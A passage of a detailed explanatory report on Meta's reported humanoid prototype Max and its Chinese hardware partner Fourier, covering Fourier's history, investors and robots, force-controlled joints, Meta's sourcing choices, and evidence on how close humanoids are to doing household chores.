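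| Balancing, moving each joint, stopping after a collision | A fast controller on the robot | Hundreds of adjustments per second or more |

Muse already works in the cloud and could stay there for the top row. But the robot also has to report back to the agent. If the cup slips and the agent doesn't find out, it will go on to the next step and tell the owner that the table is clear. The robot therefore needs to detect its own failures, and a camera may not be enough to detect that a plate is still greasy.

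The second meaning would require a Muse model trained on robot data as well as text and images. Such a model could apply what it learned about kitchens to the robot's movements, so the robot might grip a wineglass by the stem without being told to. The robot would still need a fast controller for balance. Bosworth told Heath that Meta Superintelligence Labs was working with the robotics group on a world model for a dexterous hand. That is a step in this direction, but no public evidence shows that a Muse model controls Max.

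An agent's mistakes are also harder for people to prevent in a robot than on a phone. Horne describes a Muse app for smartwatches that lets people approve the agent's tasks. That works for an email, which can wait. A person could approve "wash the glasses" the same way, but not the hundreds of small adjustments the robot then makes to its grip.

According to the Reuters report that Siegler quotes, Meta has tested a "human concierge", in which contractors quietly handled some of the phone calls that users had asked the Muse agent to make. Teleoperation would be the equivalent for a robot. It would get the chore done and give Meta training data, but it would also put a stranger in control of a machine with cameras in someone's home.

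## What is Fourier, and what has it built?

Gu Jie, also known as Alex Gu, founded Fourier in Shanghai in July 2015. The company began with rehabilitation robots, which help patients relearn movements after a stroke or injury, and still sells them. It started work on humanoids in 2019 and by 2025 was the world's sixth-largest maker of them, with about 2 percent of the market.

### From exoskeletons to humanoids

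Gu told the startup database CompassList, in *Fourier Intelligence*, that few people in China knew about rehabilitation before the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008. Many rehabilitation centers then opened across the country, and Gu, who had been interested in robots since college, learned that some of their equipment could be robotic.

Fourier unveiled its first exoskeleton, the X1, in March 2017. The X1 is a motorized frame that patients wear on their legs to practice standing and walking. According to *Fourier (company)*, an encyclopedia entry, Fourier and the US company National Instruments launched an "Android-like" open platform for other exoskeleton developers in January 2019. In 2020 Fourier began selling clinics a package of machines for training the arms, legs and balance.

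Lucia reports that an early humanoid prototype stood and walked without a tether in 2022. The GR-1 followed in 2023. Fourier's timeline calls it the industry's first mass-produced humanoid, though whether that is true depends on how many robots count as mass production. Fourier also says in the timeline that it changed its name from Fourier Intelligence in 2023, but The Robot Report's *Fourier Intelligence rebrands to Fourier and Fourier Rehab* (2024) dates the change to July 2024, when the rehabilitation business got its own brand.

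### Investors and finances

IDG Capital was an early investor in Fourier. In January 2022 SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led a round of 400 million yuan, joined by Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Fourier raised nearly 800 million yuan (about $110 million) more in early 2025. National Business Daily's *傅利叶拿下马来西亚国家级康复项目* (2026) lists Prosperity7 and several Shanghai investment companies among the investors in that round.

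The most detailed public account of Fourier's ownership comes from Runyang, a listed foam materials maker in Zhejiang. Its June 2025 announcement, *对外投资暨增资上海傅利叶智能科技有限公司的进展公告* (2025), gives the terms of a planned 300 million yuan investment in Fourier. The deal valued Fourier at 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) before the investment. The two sides had not yet signed at the time of the announcement, but the investor-research site Sacra reports that the investment closed on August 1, 2025. The Wire China's *Gu Jie 顾捷* cites the Chinese business outlet Caixin for a much lower valuation of $300 million to $500 million, but that figure may be older.

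Before the deal, Gu, the founder, personally owned 11.6 percent of Fourier, SoftBank's fund 10.1 percent and the holding company of Aramco's Prosperity7 fund 9.9 percent. Companies and funds linked to the governments of Shanghai and its Pudong district together held roughly 11 percent. Under Runyang's terms, Gu could nominate six of the eleven directors, and SoftBank, Aramco and three other investors could nominate one each. The Shanghai and Pudong investors could nominate none. One of the three other investors, a Shenzhen fund for small and medium-sized companies, probably also has some state money.

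The state has supported Fourier in other ways. By mid-2025 the company had taken on six major national research projects and twelve for the city of Shanghai. Xi Jinping met its leaders in 2023 and, according to *Fourier (company)*, asked whether people could talk to the robot and get it to do basic tasks.

Runyang's investment terms let it, in certain circumstances, make Fourier or Gu buy back its shares with 8 percent compound interest, which would cost at least 378 million yuan after three years. If Fourier later sold shares at a lower price, Runyang's purchase price would fall to match. A new round at half the price would entitle Runyang to about twice as many shares, diluting the other owners' stakes. Terms like these make it expensive for a company to accept a lower valuation, and could help explain the fundraising difficulties that Phoenix's technology desk described in November 2026.

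Sacra lists Runyang's investment as Fourier's most recent disclosed round, and Fourier seems to have no publicly known plan for a stock-market listing. Unitree, a larger Chinese rival, listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on August 19, 2026, according to 财联社's *出货已超4万台，工厂准备好为“人形”买单了吗？* (2026).

### The robots

The GR-2 figures in the table come from the aggregator page Robots in Life's *Fourier Intelligence*. The other measurements are Fourier's published specifications.

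| Robot | Introduced | Height and weight | Degrees of freedom | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 2023 | 1.65 m, 55 kg | About 40 at launch | General-purpose research and development |
| GR-2 | 2024 | 1.75 m, 63 kg | 53 | General-purpose, with more capable hands |
| N1 | April 2025 | 1.3 m, 38 kg | 23 | Open-source robot for developers |
| GR-3 | August 2025 | 1.65 m, 71 kg | 55 | Companionship and assisted care |
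| GR Nano | On display in July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The GR-2's hands have 12 degrees of freedom and touch sensors. Its strongest motors produce a peak torque (turning force) of more than 380 newton-meters, enough to hold up about 39 kilograms at the end of a one-meter lever.

Fourier gave the GR-3 a soft, padded exterior and designed it to respond to sight, sound and touch. But it weighs 16 kilograms more than the GR-1 at the same height, so it could do more harm if it fell on someone. Max reportedly weighs 48 kilograms, which is between the N1 and the GR-1, so its weight isn't enough to identify which Fourier robot, if any, it came from.

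Liu and Tao's article includes a photograph of the GR Nano at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, but no specifications. The name suggests a small robot.

### What Fourier opened with N1 and ActionNet

With the N1, Fourier published a parts list, design drawings, assembly instructions and basic control software. A university laboratory can use these to build or repair a robot, or to design a replacement forearm that fits the existing screw positions. It still has to obtain the motors and gears, which are among the hardest parts to make well. The release did not include the designs of Fourier's larger GR robots.

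In March 2025, Fourier released ActionNet, a collection of more than 30,000 recordings of its humanoids handling objects with two hands while controlled remotely by people. Developers can train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the recorded images, then let the network control the robot.

ActionNet is useful but small. If a typical recording lasts 15 seconds, its 30,000 recordings total 125 hours. They also work best for Fourier's own robot arms and hands. That would matter less to Meta if Max has similar arms, but nobody has reported that Meta used ActionNet.

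### How a joint senses resistance and yields

An ordinary factory robot controls the position of its joints. Its computer compares each joint's angle with its target angle, and the motor corrects the difference. If a person's arm is in the way, the difference remains and the motor pushes harder until the person's arm moves or the motor reaches its limit.

With force control, a robot also regulates how hard it pushes. This allows engineers to make a joint compliant, so that it gives way under pressure. A common method repeats these steps hundreds of times per second or more:

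1. Sensors measure the joint's angle, speed and torque. Some joints have a torque sensor, while others estimate torque from the electric current in the motor.
2. Software calculates the torque that a spring and a damper would produce if they were pulling the joint toward its target.
3. The motor's current changes until the measured torque matches the calculated one.
4. If the torque is much higher than the movement should need, the software treats this as a collision and stops the joint or moves it away.

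The calculation in the second step is

*τ* = *K*(*θ*₀ − *θ*) − *Dω* + *τ*₉,

where *θ*₀ is the target angle, *θ* the actual angle and *ω* the joint's speed. *K* sets the stiffness of the imaginary spring, *D* sets the damping that prevents it from bouncing, and *τ*₉ is the torque needed to hold up the limb's own weight.

Suppose someone pushes a robot's hand 5 centimeters off course, and the hand is 30 centimeters from the elbow. With a *K* of 300 newton-meters per radian, the hand pushes back with about 167 newtons, roughly the weight of 17 kilograms. With a *K* of 30, it pushes back with only 17 newtons.

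The softer setting makes the arm less precise. If the robot picks up an object one kilogram heavier than estimated, the arm sags by about 3 centimeters on the soft setting and 3 millimeters on the stiff one. Engineers therefore have to vary the stiffness, with a soft setting for helping someone into a coat and a stiffer one for putting a full glass on a shelf.

Software also cannot react instantly, so the motor and gears matter in the first few milliseconds of a collision. A gearbox that reduces a motor's speed by a factor of 100 multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning part by 10,000 (100 squared). Even a small motor, with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², adds the equivalent of 11 kilograms to the hand in this example. With a gear ratio of 10, it adds only about 0.1 kilograms. But a lower gear ratio also means less torque, so the motor has to be stronger.

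### Why rehabilitation devices need compliance

A patient recovering from a stroke may have muscles that tighten suddenly and involuntarily. An exoskeleton could injure the patient by forcing the leg through its planned step, so it has to detect the resistance and slow down or yield.

Compliance also makes the training more useful, because a patient who lets the machine do all the work gets little practice. If swinging the leg takes 30 newton-meters at the knee and the patient can manage 20, the exoskeleton should supply the missing 10, then less as the patient improves. According to a promotional page from the trade fair CR Expo, the X1 works broadly like this, adjusting the wearer's gait and the amount of help to the force the wearer applies.

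A humanoid working beside people needs some of the same abilities. A joint that produces 380 newton-meters could push with 950 newtons at a point 40 centimeters away, far more than anyone should feel from a robot reaching past them. The robot needs strong joints to get up from a crouch, so it cannot rely on weak motors for safety.

The comparison works better for arms than for legs. A humanoid falls over if its knees give way, whereas a patient in an exoskeleton usually has crutches, a harness or a therapist nearby.

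### Does this background suit Fourier to home robots?

Gu has argued that "many technologies used in rehabilitation robots are essentially applicable to humanoid robots," in remarks reposted in the forum thread *GR-3 by Fourier most adorable humanoid robot yet*. His main example was motors that are both powerful and light, which Fourier can develop itself. This is plausible, given how much the motor affects a collision. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, makes a related argument in its profile *Fourier*, that the company learned from hospitals how to build robots that people would accept around them.

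The best evidence from outside the company is about the GR-1's arms. In 2024 Yanjie Ze of Stanford and colleagues trained a GR-1 to pick up objects, pour and wipe, using demonstrations recorded in a single place. The robot then did these tasks by itself in other rooms, and the researchers ran more than 2,000 trials. But they mounted it on a height-adjustable cart instead of having it walk. The experiment supports the claim that Fourier's hardware can handle simple household tasks with someone else's AI, but it doesn't show that the company's background in rehabilitation made the hardware better.

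A Malaysian order is weaker evidence, and most of what is known about it comes from Gu. The country's social security organization, PERKESO, began working with Fourier in 2022 and has since bought a rehabilitation package worth at least 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). PERKESO is presumably satisfied with the machines, since it returned after several years. But the humanoid part of the project is for clinical validation, so its benefit to patients has not yet been established.

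Homes are also harder for robots than clinics, in ways that better joints do not solve. An exoskeleton touches one patient at known places, usually with a professional watching, and does not have to search a room for objects. National Business Daily reports that the care-robot industry sees hospitals as its most mature market and is still refining products for homes. Gu said Fourier would prove itself in hospitals first and move to communities and homes later. A family kitchen is a complex setting, and Gu said the company still has to work out how its humanoids will adapt to such settings.

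Meta reportedly wanted Max to have some abilities that have little to do with rehabilitation. Lucia, citing The Information, reports that the robot was meant to recognize voices from five meters away and gestures from three, maintain eye contact, and show when it was listening or unsure. These abilities depend mostly on microphones, cameras and AI. Fourier's work on the GR-3 is more relevant to them than the X1 is.

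Fourier's experience in rehabilitation probably gives it a real advantage in making joints that are safe to touch, but only a modest one in housework. 1X developed NEO without that background. A fair test would compare how hard Fourier's robots and their competitors hit a dummy and how well they do the same chores, but no one seems to have published one.

### How Fourier ranks against Unitree and AgiBot

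Fourier sells far fewer humanoids than China's two largest makers. The research firm Omdia estimates that AgiBot accounted for 39 percent of about 13,000 robots in 2025, Unitree for 32 percent and Fourier for 2 percent (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). That is about 260 robots for Fourier, compared with 5,168 for AgiBot. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that Unitree shipped 4,200 and that Fourier was among the companies that shipped between 150 and 500 each.

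The gap probably widened in 2026. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids and Unitree more than 7,000 in the first half of the year, according to figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, reported in 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). Fourier was not in the top five, so by Counterpoint's count it shipped no more than fifth-placed Leju's 650.

These numbers matter for reliability. A fault that affects one robot in a thousand each year would turn up about five times among the humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025, but probably not at all among Fourier's 260. The numbers are a poor guide to which company would make the best home robot, since few of the machines went to homes.

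## Why did Meta go to Shanghai for the robot's body?

Meta probably chose Fourier because Fourier could supply a customized humanoid within months, letting Meta put most of its own effort into software. Meta has not publicly explained the choice. It has said only that some components are hard to obtain in the United States, which is more a reason to buy abroad than to choose Fourier in particular.

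### How the two teams worked

Liu and Tao relay that, according to The Information's sources, Meta's robotics team traveled to China to work with Fourier. Li-Chen Miller spent almost two months at the factory, which would be about two-thirds of the build time if her whole stay fell within it. The retellings do not give the number of engineers who went or describe their work.

A senior manager on site can save a lot of time, because Shanghai is 15 hours ahead of California in summer. If an engineer in Shanghai finds at 10 a.m. that a camera doesn't fit in the robot's head, it is 7 p.m. the previous day in California, and the engineer might wait until the next morning for a decision. A vice president on site can approve a different camera that same morning.

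Miller leads product, not engineering, so her presence suggests that Meta had firm ideas about how Max should look and behave. That fits the reported changes to the body's proportions, head, screen and cameras. Her presence is weaker evidence that Meta's staff designed the joints or the frame.

### What the job advertisements imply

Meta's job advertisements in China are evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. 快科技 reports that Meta advertised in September for a supplier development engineer in Shanghai, who would mainly help take robots from prototype to large-scale production. Such engineers usually visit factories, check that the factories can make the same part thousands of times without defects, and help them solve problems. Meta would hardly need one to buy a few sample robots, because Fourier would deal with its own suppliers.

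Meta advertised in October for a product design engineer in Shenzhen, and it also sought technical project managers there. The jobs also cover mass production. Shenzhen is a center of electronics manufacturing about 1,200 kilometers from Shanghai, where Fourier is based. If Meta expected Fourier to remain its only hardware partner, Shanghai would be the more natural place for a designer. The Shenzhen jobs suggest that Meta wants to design some hardware itself and to have a choice of manufacturers.

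Several job advertisements that emphasize mass production are better evidence that Meta is interested in manufacturing than one would be. However, employers often mention mass production in advertisements for hardware jobs to attract experienced people, and Meta may not have filled the jobs. The advertisements do not contradict Meta's statement that it has no plan to sell the current prototypes.

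### Speed

Speed is the reason that best fits the reported facts, since Fourier already had working humanoids to adapt.

Being close to suppliers also helps. Engineers rarely get a part right the first time, and the wait for each new version often matters more than how fast they work. For illustration, suppose each version of a wrist takes four days to design, fit and test. If a nearby workshop delivers the parts in three days, the team can try about 12 versions in 90 days. If the parts take three weeks to arrive, it can try only three or four.

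Meta could also have used workshops in California, some of which are very fast. Fourier's advantage would be greatest for specialized parts such as motors and gearboxes, which a general machine shop cannot make.

### Components that are hard to buy in the United States

Meta's spokesperson made the remark about components in a reply to The Information on October 31, 2026, or shortly before. The original English wording does not seem to have circulated beyond that article. 快科技 published only a Chinese paraphrase, on November 3, under a stronger headline in which Meta responds that buying parts in the United States is "too hard". In the paraphrase, the spokesperson does not mention China or name any component.

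Other companies do report this problem. MassRobotics, a US robotics industry organization, collected responses from 14 companies between August 17 and 23, 2026, and also conducted interviews. *从FCC限制到白宫公告* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the companies repeatedly named motors, sensors, power supplies and robot arms as hard to buy or expensive in the United States. They most wanted industry organizations to provide a vetted network of domestic suppliers.

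Fourteen companies is a small sample, and they were responding to new US restrictions on foreign-made robots. Those that relied on foreign manufacturing had a reason to stress the difficulty, while those that already manufactured mainly in the United States were more likely to see the restrictions as an opportunity.

Matic assembles cleaning robots in Mountain View, California. Federal procurement rules count a product as a domestic end product only if it is made in the United States and domestic components make up a set share of its component cost, currently 65 percent. The Verge reported in October 2026, according to 虎嗅网, that the parts Matic bought from US suppliers did not yet reach that share. A humanoid has many more motors than a wheeled cleaning robot, so its maker would probably find the threshold even harder to meet.

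The White House also acknowledged the shortage in an October 28 proclamation on imports of robots and industrial machinery. Citing a Commerce Department investigation, it found that the United States depends on imports for most types of robots, machinery and their parts. The administration had a reason to emphasize this dependence because it was arguing for trade measures, but companies that oppose such measures describe much the same shortage.

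Small shortages can cause long delays in a robot project. If a robot needs ten specialized parts and each independently has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). An established maker like Fourier can avoid much of this risk by using parts it already stocks for its own robots.

But parts that are scarce in the United States may be available in several other countries. Japanese companies have long made some of the best reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. Most industrial robots in the United States come from Japan and Europe, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Meta could have imported components from Japan or Europe and assembled Max in California. China's advantage is that it makes motors, reducers, sensors and complete humanoids all in one country, often at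 lower prices.

### Cost

Chinese humanoids are generally cheaper, but estimates of the difference vary a lot. *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley finding that they cost at least 20 percent less than foreign models on average, partly because they use more local parts. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that Chinese humanoids cost "only a fraction" of comparable US products.

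Morgan Stanley also estimated in 2025 that the parts for a robot like Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. These figures come from an analyst's model, not actual invoices, but they are the most direct comparison available.

The two Morgan Stanley estimates can both be right. Many foreign robots already contain Chinese parts, so their makers get some of the same savings. Building a robot without any Chinese suppliers would cost much more than building it outside China with some Chinese parts. Companies also base prices on what buyers will pay, so a robot's price can be far from the cost of its parts.

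Prices for Chinese humanoids vary widely. Chan reports that Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup, charges about $99,000 for its main humanoid, while EngineAI in Shenzhen sells a basic version for about $26,600. Some Chinese models cost less than $6,000. The robots differ in size, hands and intended use, so the price of a cheap dancing robot is a poor guide to the cost of building a good one for housework.

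The cost of parts probably mattered little for Max. By Morgan Stanley's numbers, Chinese suppliers would save Meta $85,000 per robot, or $850,000 for ten prototypes. If Meta has a team of 100 engineers who each cost $400,000 a year, which is a guess, it spends nearly that much on them every week. Finishing a month earlier would therefore be worth far more to Meta than cheaper parts.

For a consumer product, though, an extra $85,000 for parts would make the robot too expensive for almost every household. If Meta is serious about eventually selling a home robot, it has good reason to learn early how Chinese suppliers make parts cheaply. The advertisement for a supplier engineer fits that aim.

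### Who else could have supplied a body?

China makes most of the world's humanoids. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives these estimates from the research firm Omdia for 2025:

| Maker | Country | Humanoids shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | China | More than 5,000 |
| AgiBot | China | More than 5,000 |
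| Tesla | United States | A few hundred or fewer |
| Figure AI | United States | A few hundred or fewer |
| All makers | Worldwide | About 15,000 |

Unitree and AgiBot together therefore accounted for at least two-thirds of the total. In June, Chan had cited an Omdia total of just over 13,000, so Omdia apparently raised its estimate. Barclays puts China's share of the humanoids deployed in 2025 at around 85 percent.

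These figures are a good explanation for choosing China but a poor one for choosing Fourier. Fourier shipped only a few hundred humanoids in 2025, which may be no more than Tesla or Figure shipped. If Meta had mainly wanted a partner that had already made thousands of robots, Unitree or AgiBot would have been the obvious choice.

Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Meta had talked to Figure and Unitree. Neither Meta nor Figure seems to have explained publicly why no partnership followed. It is unclear whether the two companies negotiated seriously, since Bloomberg described only discussions about Meta's plans.

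The simplest explanation is that Figure wants to sell complete robots with its own AI, so supplying a body for Meta's software would have helped a competitor. Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI that same month and soon presented its own robot foundation model, Helix. It did not need Meta's money either, since investors valued it at $39 billion in September 2025.

Other US companies had similar conflicts. Tesla is developing both the body and the AI of Optimus, and Apptronik was already working with Google DeepMind. There is no public evidence that Meta approached either company about a body, but several of the strongest potential American suppliers in 2026 were Meta's rivals or partners of its rivals.

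Fourier had more reason than Figure to agree. It was much smaller and, according to the industry sources who spoke to Phoenix's technology desk, was willing to spend its own money on samples for famous customers. If the sources are right, Meta got a partner that would customize its robot and bear some of the cost.

Politics may also have counted against Unitree. ABC News reports that by late July the Pentagon had listed Unitree among companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military or aid it. Beijing objected. The listing may have come after Meta chose Fourier, but members of Congress had been calling for action against Unitree since 2025, and Meta's lawyers would surely have noticed.

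### Keeping Meta's effort for software

Buying a body also fits Andrew Bosworth's view that software is the bottleneck. If he is right, a month that Meta's engineers spend redesigning a knee is mostly wasted. But nobody can test the software on a walking robot until the knee works, so an existing body lets both the hardware and software groups start sooner.

Meta has not given up on hardware. It recruited Sangbae Kim, the roboticist behind the MIT Cheetah, and was building Metabot before it reportedly worked with Fourier. It may want Fourier's robots for testing software while its own engineers develop a later body. It may also have found Metabot harder to build than expected. No public evidence favors either explanation.

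Working with a Chinese partner may have seemed normal to Meta. Goertek, a Chinese contract manufacturer, has long assembled Meta's Quest headsets, so Reality Labs, the division responsible for both headsets and humanoids, was already used to designing a device in California and having a Chinese company build it.

### Chen Jing's explanation

Chen Jing gives the fullest published explanation of the partnership. He argues that Meta is strong in AI but relatively weak in manufacturing, while Fourier has experience of mass production and much lower costs than US companies. He thinks this would explain why Meta chose Fourier over an American company.

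He was reasoning from the press report and began with "If the reported partnership is accurate". Liu and Tao do not suggest that he had any information from Meta or Fourier, so his comments are not independent evidence of the partnership or of Meta's reasoning.

Some of his argument is also too general. He compares Fourier with American companies but does not explain why Meta would prefer it to Unitree or AgiBot, which have far more experience with mass production. He adds that China's demand for factory automation produces useful training data. This data is an advantage for factory robots, but recordings of machines moving boxes would not teach Max much about folding shirts.

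The state-run Global Times presents the partnership as evidence that separating the American and Chinese robot industries is unrealistic. Chen Jing's point about complementary strengths is still reasonable. Chan, drawing on other sources, similarly reports that the United States is ahead by some measures in AI for robots, while China is ahead in mass production and hardware supply.

### Nvidia's robot on a Unitree body

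Nvidia publicly made a similar choice a few months earlier. In June 2026, it and Unitree presented the H2 Plus, a humanoid reference design that other developers can build on. Unitree supplies the body, and the software comes from Nvidia's Isaac GR00T, a set of AI models and tools for developing humanoids.

The H2 Plus is meant for robotics researchers in general, giving different laboratories the same advanced hardware and open software. Meta reportedly had Max built for its own research. Nvidia also sells computers to many robot makers, and apparently made the one in Max, so it can profit whichever body succeeds. Meta would be much more exposed than Nvidia if it built a consumer robot around one supplier's body.

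Lightberry, a US startup, may be a closer comparison. Its Lumi robot uses the mechanical base of Unitree's G1, but Lightberry replaces the sensors, onboard computer and software. The company has promised to move manufacturing to the United States in stages, starting with the torso, head and hands. Meta could eventually do the same with a Fourier body, though it has not announced plans to.

These examples show that Meta's approach is not unusual, but it may still be risky. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at Omdia, warned in July that the US restrictions could affect collaborations between American and Chinese technology companies. Work on Max 2 reportedly began in September, so the restrictions did not immediately end Meta's partnership with Fourier.

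### What Meta risks

The main risk is dependence on China. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for certain rare-earth magnets, which powerful small motors need, and Elon Musk said this affected Tesla's Optimus robot. Tesla was building Optimus in the United States, so Meta could not have avoided the problem entirely by assembling Max in California.

But relying on Fourier for the whole body is a bigger commitment than importing magnets. If either government stopped the collaboration, Meta could lose spare joints, repairs, updates to the low-level motor software, and help from the people who know how the robot works. It could buy another body, but would have to retrain or adapt much of its control software. Recordings made with Max's hands would also be less useful for a robot with different hands.

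Meta could reduce this risk by testing its software on several bodies from the start. That would be sensible anyway if the company still intends to license the software to other robot makers. It would also cost much less now than after years of work with a single robot.

The second risk is that Meta's ideas leak. Fourier's engineers must have seen at least some of what Meta wants from a home robot, including the head design and camera placement. They could use what they learned in Fourier's own products or in work for another customer. A contract may forbid this, but neither company has published one, and the engineers would still remember which designs failed.

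Meta can use Fourier's hardware without sharing its AI models. Fourier needs to tell Meta which commands the joints accept and what data the sensors return, but it doesn't need a copy of the neural network that sends the commands. Meta could run its largest models in its own data centers and install the smaller ones only after a robot leaves the factory. The secondhand accounts don't describe what precautions Meta took.

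Fourier is taking a similar risk, because Meta may no longer need it if Meta learns enough to design a body and find suppliers. Meta's staff reportedly spent weeks in Fourier's factory, where they could learn how an experienced company assembles and tests a humanoid. Meta then advertised jobs for hardware engineers in China.

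## How close is a robot like Max to doing housework?

A robot like Max is probably close to doing a few simple chores some of the time, but far from doing housework reliably. Nobody has publicly shown Max doing any chore. In the best comparable test of 2026, a humanoid from Figure AI succeeded in 56 percent of its attempts to tidy toys, fold towels or make a bed in homes it had never been in.

Like Chen's headline, the one in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) overstates what Max can do. It calls Max "chore-performing", but the first sentence describes a prototype "designed to help with household chores". The most advanced ability reported is picking up small objects, so other companies' robots are the best guide to what Max might do, although Meta's software could be better or worse than theirs.

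### How a robot turns a request into movements

Many of the robots that attempt varied chores now use a robot foundation model. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one in detail, from the US company Physical Intelligence. If someone asks the robot to put food on the table, it works roughly like this:

1. Up to four cameras supply the current view and a few frames from the last several seconds. Sensors add the position of each joint.
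2. A language-based model picks the next small step, such as pushing the button that opens the microwave. A person can also supply this step.
3. An image-generating model draws what the cameras should see shortly if the step goes well. The picture can show details that are awkward to put into words, such as how the robot should grip a handle.
4. The main model combines the camera views, the instruction and the picture, and produces the next 50 target positions for the joints.
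5. The robot moves through the first 15 or 25 of these positions while the model prepares the next batch from newer images. Most of the company's robots run at 50 positions per second, so the model updates the movement every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

The fourth step uses a method called flow matching. In training, software takes a recorded movement *a* and some random noise *ε*, and mixes them:

*x* = (1 − *s*)*ε* + *sa*

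Here *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives *x*, *s* and the camera images, and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot, the model turns new noise into a usable movement by taking five steps in the predicted direction.

Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the people in the training data reached around the left side of a vase and half around the right, a network that learned the average would push the robot's arm straight into the vase. With flow matching, the model can produce a motion that goes around one side.

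The training data for π0.7 includes clumsy and failed attempts. Each recording has labels for speed, quality and any mistakes, so the model can learn what a bad attempt looks like without copying it. When the model runs on a robot, the engineers always ask for the highest quality and no mistakes.

The main model has about 5 billion parameters and the image generator has 14 billion. At two bytes per parameter, they need about 38 gigabytes together, so both would fit in the memory of either version of Jetson Thor, Max's reported computer. They may not run fast enough on it, however.

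Physical Intelligence's robots are arms with two-fingered grippers, fixed in place or mounted on a mobile base. A humanoid also has to balance while it reaches. Figure's *Helix* describes splitting the work between a slow model and a fast one that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times per second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, which adds a third layer that Figure trained entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. In this version, the fast model receives images from cameras in the head and palms and signals from touch sensors in the fingertips, and it controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

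### Why homes are hard

A home robot has to cope with whatever people leave on the floor each day, in rooms that its training data did not include, whereas a factory can keep the lighting constant and put every part in the same place.

Soft objects are difficult for robots to handle because they have no fixed shape. A robot can pick up a mug using little more than the mug's position and angle, but a towel can crumple in countless ways and changes shape with every tug.

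Transparent objects are hard for a robot to locate. Many depth cameras project infrared light and work out distances from the light that comes back. Much of the light passes through a wineglass, so the camera may measure the distance to the wall behind it. Clutter also hides objects, so in a full sink the robot may see only the end of a fork and have to move a pan to reach the rest.

Stairs are a separate problem, which the extra sensors planned for Max 2 should help with.

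Long chores are hard even if each step is easy, because every step is another chance to fail. If a chore has *n* steps and the robot completes each one with probability *p*, it completes the whole chore with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps at 98 percent each, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent.

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step chore |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |
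| 99.9% | 98% |

This assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never recovers from one. If the robot notices and fixes half of its errors, its success rate per step rises from 98 to 99 percent, and it completes 82 percent of the chores. Noticing and fixing errors may therefore be as valuable as a steadier grip, although a dropped wineglass is harder to fix than a dropped sock.

### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

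Figure published the most informative test of household chores on September 17, 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoid try three chores in them without teleoperation, using a new model called Helix 2.5. The counts come from 박정환's 2026 post on the Korean forum for the machine-learning software PyTorch, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, which transcribes them from Figure's chart.

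| Chore | What counted as success | Helix 2.5 | Same design without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the cover in place, cover flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
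| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Staff scattered the toys and left the towels crumpled. None of the toys, towels or bedding appeared in the training data for these chores. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was also blind, which presumably means the judges did not know which model was controlling the robot.

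The robot worked in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects, but, as *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技) points out, the chores were not new to it. Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on each of the three chores elsewhere and used a separately tuned copy of the model for each one, so the result does not show that the robot could also load a dishwasher if its owner asked.

Figure also chose the chores, ran the trials and has robots to sell. No outside group seems to have repeated the test. The strict scoring and the publication of a 40 percent result make the test more credible than a highlights video. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) notes Figure's own caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

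The toy result shows how errors add up. If each trial had 14 toys and the robot was equally likely to succeed with each, an overall success rate of 40 percent implies about 94 percent per toy (0.4 to the power of 1/14). The robot may therefore have put away most of the toys in many of the trials it failed. A parent might be quite happy with 13 toys out of 14, so the strict score is a little harsh for this chore, though it would be fair for turning off every burner on a stove.

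Speed is a smaller problem. 智东西, another Chinese technology outlet, reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that the robot in one of Figure's videos took more than five minutes to fold four towels. In a tidying video, after a person handed it the basket, it missed an object on its first attempt and tried again from a different angle, a kind of recovery that long chores need. Few owners would mind slow folding if they could leave the house while the robot worked, but with a 56 percent success rate they would have to check the results.

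### Results from other robots and simulations

Physical Intelligence's results are also encouraging but harder to compare. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. They report high success rates, but these are the share of individual instructions that the robot followed. A robot that follows 90 percent of instructions would complete a six-instruction chore only about 53 percent of the time.

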